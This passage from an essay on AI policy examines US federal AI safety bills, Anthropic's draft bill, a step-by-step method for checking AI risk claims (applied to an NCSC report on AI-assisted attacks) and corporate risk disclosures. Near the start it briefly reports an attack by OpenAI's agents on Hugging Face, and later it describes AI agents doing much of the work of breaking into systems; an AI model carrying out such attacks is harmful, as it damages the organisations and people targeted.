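Companies had used almost the same phrases to argue against regulation. An analyst who counted those phrases would mistake Obernolte for an opponent of the rules he was proposing. He may have adopted the industry's view, or used its language to win over colleagues who held it. The bill's supporters borrowed authority as well. A press release published by Capitol Releases quotes several outside endorsements, including one from Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, who praised the idea of a "competitive market of independent verifiers", an approach Fathom itself promotes.

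A summer of incidents followed, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. On 14 September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would still have overridden state laws. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had appeared only six days earlier, so it is unlikely to have started the negotiators' work, though it probably increased the pressure on them.

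Two days later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and the preservation of state powers (ARI, 2026). They cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts as reasons. The letter is good evidence of how campaigners used the incidents, but not of what changed senators' minds, because campaigners choose the reasons they expect to persuade people.

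In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder. This looks like the strategy that critics of alarm had predicted, in which a company helps to create concern and then proposes a mild law to address it.

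Congress has not followed Anthropic's lead so far. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones:

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
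| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |

If Hashim's assessment of Anthropic's draft is right, even the least demanding of these bills goes further than the company proposed. Anthropic helped put the danger on the agenda but did not gain control over the solution. Schiff's bill also revives the licensing that Altman recommended in 2023 and rejected in 2025. Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

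None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Leading the Future wanted the opposite, so its spending can't explain the change. Neither can rivalry with China, which was just as intense in 2026 as in 2025, when officials used it to justify deregulation. The Mythos announcement and the summer's incidents were new, unlike warnings about extinction, and they explain the timing better than any of these other factors. Legislators also had electoral reasons to change course, because public hostility to AI had grown and the industry's candidates had just done badly in the midterm elections.

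Spending and framing may still have helped prevent a law. More than three years after the first hearings, Congress has not passed binding safety rules for the most advanced models, which suits companies that want none. But Congress also fails to pass most bills that no industry opposes. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 federal bills on AI in the two years to January 2025, and hardly any became law.

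## How can such a claim be checked?

The members of Congress weighing the bills of December 2026 hear about AI risk from companies on every side, often with an official's or a scientist's name attached to the claim. They can test most such claims without technical training, and so can an ordinary reader, by taking these steps in order:

1. Find the original statement.
2. Compare its wording and context with the version in circulation.
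3. Ask whether the speaker is an expert on this exact point.
4. List the money, shares, board seats and contracts that connect the speaker to anyone who benefits.
5. Look for the method behind any number.
6. Ask whether independent experts agree.
7. Compare the claim with what the company says where false statements carry legal penalties.

Checking in this order saves time. If a minister never made the remark, nobody needs to investigate shareholdings. The ransomware figure from MIT and Safe Security, however, had a real source that was easy to find, and it was discredited only when people examined the method.

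### A headline from November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the news site The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had seen more attacks involving AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The Record belongs to Recorded Future, a company that sells information about cyber threats, so its newsroom was quoting an official body about a danger that is good for its owner's business. The article is careful journalism, which makes it a useful test, because a checking procedure should be able to recognize an honest report as well as catch a dishonest one.

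Martin links to the original, an NCSC blog post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Johnson (2026), a reporter at another outlet, quotes the same word, "marked", in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, so the quotation appears accurate.

The wording shifted a little. Martin calls the attacks "AI-driven" in his headline but "assisted by artificial intelligence" in his first sentence, which could mean much less. The stronger term is fairly accurate here, because the NCSC was describing software that lets AI agents do much of the work of breaking in. The headline's larger omission is the agency's emphasis on familiar weaknesses. Martin includes this further down, quoting the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools "provide no new capability". A vendor who copied only the headline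 into a brochure would leave out the advice that customers should fix their old problems first.

The context of a claim can change even when its wording does not. Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had forecast that AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026) kept that phrase. The technology blog The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, followed its summary of the forecast with a comment from a marketing director at Ridge Security, which sells automated security testing. Readers who trust the agency could easily extend that trust to the company.

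The blog's headline also turned "highly likely" into "likely". On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, the first means a probability of roughly 80 to 90 per cent and the second 55 to 75. The headline of the agency's own announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), omits the probability and describes the country as "facing" such attacks within two years. Anyone looking for an original statement should therefore try to find the assessment on which the press release is based.

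David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote the November post with an incident handler and a data scientist. They are well placed to know what victims are reporting to the agency, which is the point at issue, though their expertise wouldn't extend to whether a particular vendor's product works. Chismon had also predicted in September that AI-enabled attacks would grow, because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted at the time that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software repairs that summer. Two months later, Chismon and his colleagues reported an increase. This counts slightly in his favour, although people who have predicted something may also be quick to see it.

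Recorded Future's interest is plain from the site's full name, "The Record from Recorded Future News". The NCSC doesn't profit from the company's sales, but it has its own aims. When it announced the 2028 forecast, it blamed "tech on the cheap" and called for urgent investment in security. It also brings in staff from companies part-time through a scheme called Industry 100. A suspicious reader could search the British government's published contracts for payments to Recorded Future. These connections are worth knowing about, but they aren't a reason to doubt that the agency saw what it described.

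The weakest point is the size of the rise, because "marked" isn't a number. The NCSC relied on reports from organisations, which can increase because there are more attacks, because victims have become better at recognising an AI agent, or because more victims come forward. The IT Nerd gives the agency's count of 1,831 reported attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant. That count covers attacks of every kind and stops just before the period in which the NCSC saw the rise, so a brochure that printed it beside the claim would give a false measure of the rise.

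Another check is whether others agree. Johnson's headline mentions "threat companies" as well as the NCSC. These companies see their own customers' data, so their view is some evidence, but like Recorded Future they benefit from concern about attacks. People with a reason to disagree are more informative. In September, Johnson had interviewed security experts for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026). They rejected the gloomier forecasts and thought that well-established precautions could largely control the danger. They disputed that the threat was unstoppable, which is compatible with a rise in attacks through familiar weaknesses.

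The agency's position has since changed. In early December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post about the progress of the most advanced models. The phrase "no new capability" described the tools attackers were using in November. A company that quoted it now to play down AI-enabled attacks would mislead people just as badly as one that quoted only the "marked rise".

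The legal comparison doesn't help in this case. Recorded Future doesn't sell shares to the public. Mastercard, which bought it in 2024, does file annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but a payment company's account of its own risks can't confirm that attacks rose in Britain. So the headline holds with qualifications. Competent officials did report an increase in attacks, but its size is unknown and the attacks mostly exploit old weaknesses.

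### What companies tell investors

Legal filings are more useful when a company is talking about itself, because they can include commercial information that its safety reports leave out. In its safety reports, Anthropic treats the automation of AI research as a source of risk. According to Mowshowitz, the company presents the same process, "closing the loop", as the core of its business plan in its prospectus, and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

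American public companies must also describe their most significant risks every year in a form called the 10-K. False or incomplete statements can lead to fines, shareholder lawsuits or criminal charges. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these forms, from over 7,000 companies, for words such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 per cent in the filings for 2020 to 43 per cent in those for 2024.

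The search was accurate. Of the 385 matches that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues checked by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI. But the mentions could be very brief, averaging 2.7 sentences per company. The researchers also read 444 sentences from 50 companies and found that many were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. Legal and competitive risks came up most often. Of all companies, 26 per cent listed AI among their risks without mentioning it in the description of their business. They may be worried about other people's AI, or their lawyers may have copied the wording from a competitor's filing.

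Lawyers have the same reason to list too many risks in a 10-K as they had in Anthropic's prospectus, so a 10-K is more useful for exposing false reassurance than false alarm. If a company tells legislators that a danger is speculative but tells shareholders that the same danger could seriously damage the business, it has a contradiction to explain. If it warns both, the filing doesn't confirm that the company believes the warning, because its lawyers may have included the risk just to be thorough.

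The form also concerns harm to the company, which may differ from harm to everyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the public and proposes a second one written for the public.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond legal filings. It used 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900 to check whether each company acknowledged any of 24 risks. An AI model coded the documents first, and people reviewed every classification. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62 per cent, plus or minus about eight points.

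The risks that companies acknowledged bore little relation to how serious experts thought they were. Companies acknowledged discrimination most often, with 41 of the top 100 doing so. None acknowledged that AI might concentrate power among those who control it, or that competition might lead developers to neglect safety, although a panel of 272 specialists had ranked both among the most serious risks. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose models, 11 mentioned discrimination and only two mentioned misalignment. That fits Garrison Lovely's observation that the biggest technology firms seldom talk about catastrophe. But the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers best known for raising alarm, because they were not listed on a stock exchange when Saeri and colleagues drew it.

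The 32 per cent of companies that acknowledged no risk are not necessarily careless. Some may use little AI, and others may manage its risks well but keep quiet to avoid helping competitors or attracting criticism. Some may have done nothing. In the study, 71 of the top 100 companies described some precaution but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three must have reported precautions without naming any of the 24 dangers. A company that does name a danger may have done nothing about it.

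Saeri and colleagues state that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, and that some of the companies they studied help fund their research group. The results do not make any company in the sample look good, so it is hard to see how the money could have biased them.

### What institutions can require

A legislator's assistant can't spend an afternoon checking every quotation. Parliaments, journals, newspapers and regulators could save her much of the work by requiring whoever makes a claim to supply the relevant facts.

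People usually ask for a declaration of interests, which can help by changing the conduct of the person who has to make it. In 2009 Massachusetts began requiring drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors. Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda compared doctors near the state border with doctors just across it, and found that prescriptions fell in all three classes of drug they studied. The pattern suggested that doctors were watching themselves more closely. Research cited by Saeri and colleagues found a similar effect on companies. British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent, relative to European peers, once they had to publish them in their annual reports.

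Declarations are a much less reliable guide for the people who read them. In a trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) showed some peer reviewers the authors' declared conflicts and withheld them from others. Both groups gave the papers practically the same scores. In the coin-jar experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, disclosure made the advisers more biased. Declarations also have to be complete to help, and most of those McDonald and colleagues examined from tobacco-funded authors were not.

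Funding disclosure extends the same idea to organisations, such as the non-profit Build American AI, which need not name its donors. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2013) showed people an attack advertisement by an outside political group. Those who were also told about the group's donors supported the attacked candidate more, apparently because they discounted the message. The effect depended partly on how the information was presented. Disclosure can also fail to reach readers, as it did in the British campaign against plain cigarette packs. A useful rule would require anyone who submits a study to a legislature to state who paid for it, even if the study already does.

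The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty goes further. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their health policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines adopted in 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible. A 2017 assessment by Gary Fooks and colleagues found that governments have carried this out unevenly. In 2010, for example, the Philippines told civil servants to avoid unnecessary contact with the industry, but an earlier law gave the industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco regulation.

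It is hard to tell whether Article 5.3 reduces the tobacco industry's influence, because the governments that apply it strictly may be the ones that already wanted strict tobacco policies. It would also need changes to work for AI. The guidelines assume that tobacco companies' interests can never be reconciled with public health. Few people would say that about a company whose models find flaws in hospital software, and officials who test a model need to talk to the engineers who built it. Publishing officials' meetings with industry is a more modest measure, and it has already been of some use. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed could say what share of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI were with industry only because the Commission keeps a public record.

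Changing who pays the evaluator has the best evidence behind it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors kept reporting readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 plants. For some of them, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

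Since the experiment introduced several changes together, nobody can say how much of the effect came from the central fund alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than an AI model's tendency to deceive. Still, AI developers could similarly pay into a public fund that assigned evaluators to them, which would suit paid auditors in particular. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models with public money, but it relies heavily on developers' cooperation to see models before their release.

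### Does accuracy miss the point?

In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan and two colleagues argue that all this checking addresses the wrong problem (Chowdhary, Zhang and Green, 2026). They define hype as speculative stories that make AI seem transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. Most critics object that the stories are inaccurate and want to teach the public more about the technology. Green and his colleagues say hype does its damage by entrenching AI, concentrating money and power in the industry, spreading AI rapidly through the economy and leaving citizens with little say. They therefore call for "not literacy, but contestation", which means undermining the legitimacy of the people who spread hype and building enough collective power to pursue something else.

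*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats AI as a project through which its funders and developers sustain networks of wealth and power. Liberal Currents' *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* makes a milder version of the argument, that rebutting false claims "is and remains important" but is rarely sufficient.

Someone who spends a week refuting a company's claim has let the company choose what they work on that week. A claim can also pass all seven checks and still help entrench its author. For example, even if a model can do the work of a city's benefits office, residents may still prefer that people decide who receives benefits, and evidence about the model's accuracy will not settle that for them.

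People who want to contest a company's power have to decide what to demand, and this often depends on whether the company's warnings are true. Anthropic, for example, gave only a group of large companies access to Claude Mythos. If the danger was exaggerated, campaigners might reasonably demand the same access for smaller firms and public bodies. But if it was real, wider access could help criminals do serious harm, and campaigners would do better to demand that a public authority decide who gets the model.

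Discrediting the speaker doesn't help to choose between them. A speaker's interest doesn't show that the warning is false, just as Pollock's red light doesn't show that the object isn't red. A movement that discredited every executive who warned about AI would discredit the accurate warnings too. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that some critics have already made this mistake, and that people who regard the technology as fake leave themselves nothing to do except dispel a myth.

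Protest that treats "AI" as a single thing can help the companies. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out that the term covers many unrelated technologies, and that campaigns against all of them at once make AI sound like the autonomous force that executives describe. They go too far in concluding that policies to govern "AI" must fail, since a law can define the systems and uses it covers, as the EU's AI Act does. But a campaign against a named hiring tool has a better target than one against AI, and its organisers will need to find out what the tool does.

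People may not have to choose between education and contestation. *AI Literacy* (2026) argues for teaching people not only how AI systems work but also to question who controls them and to take part in governing them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), on how people challenge AI systems that affect them, recommends shared collections of documented harms and legal and technical tools that one group can pass on to the next. Such a collection is only useful in a courtroom or a hearing if somebody has checked its contents.
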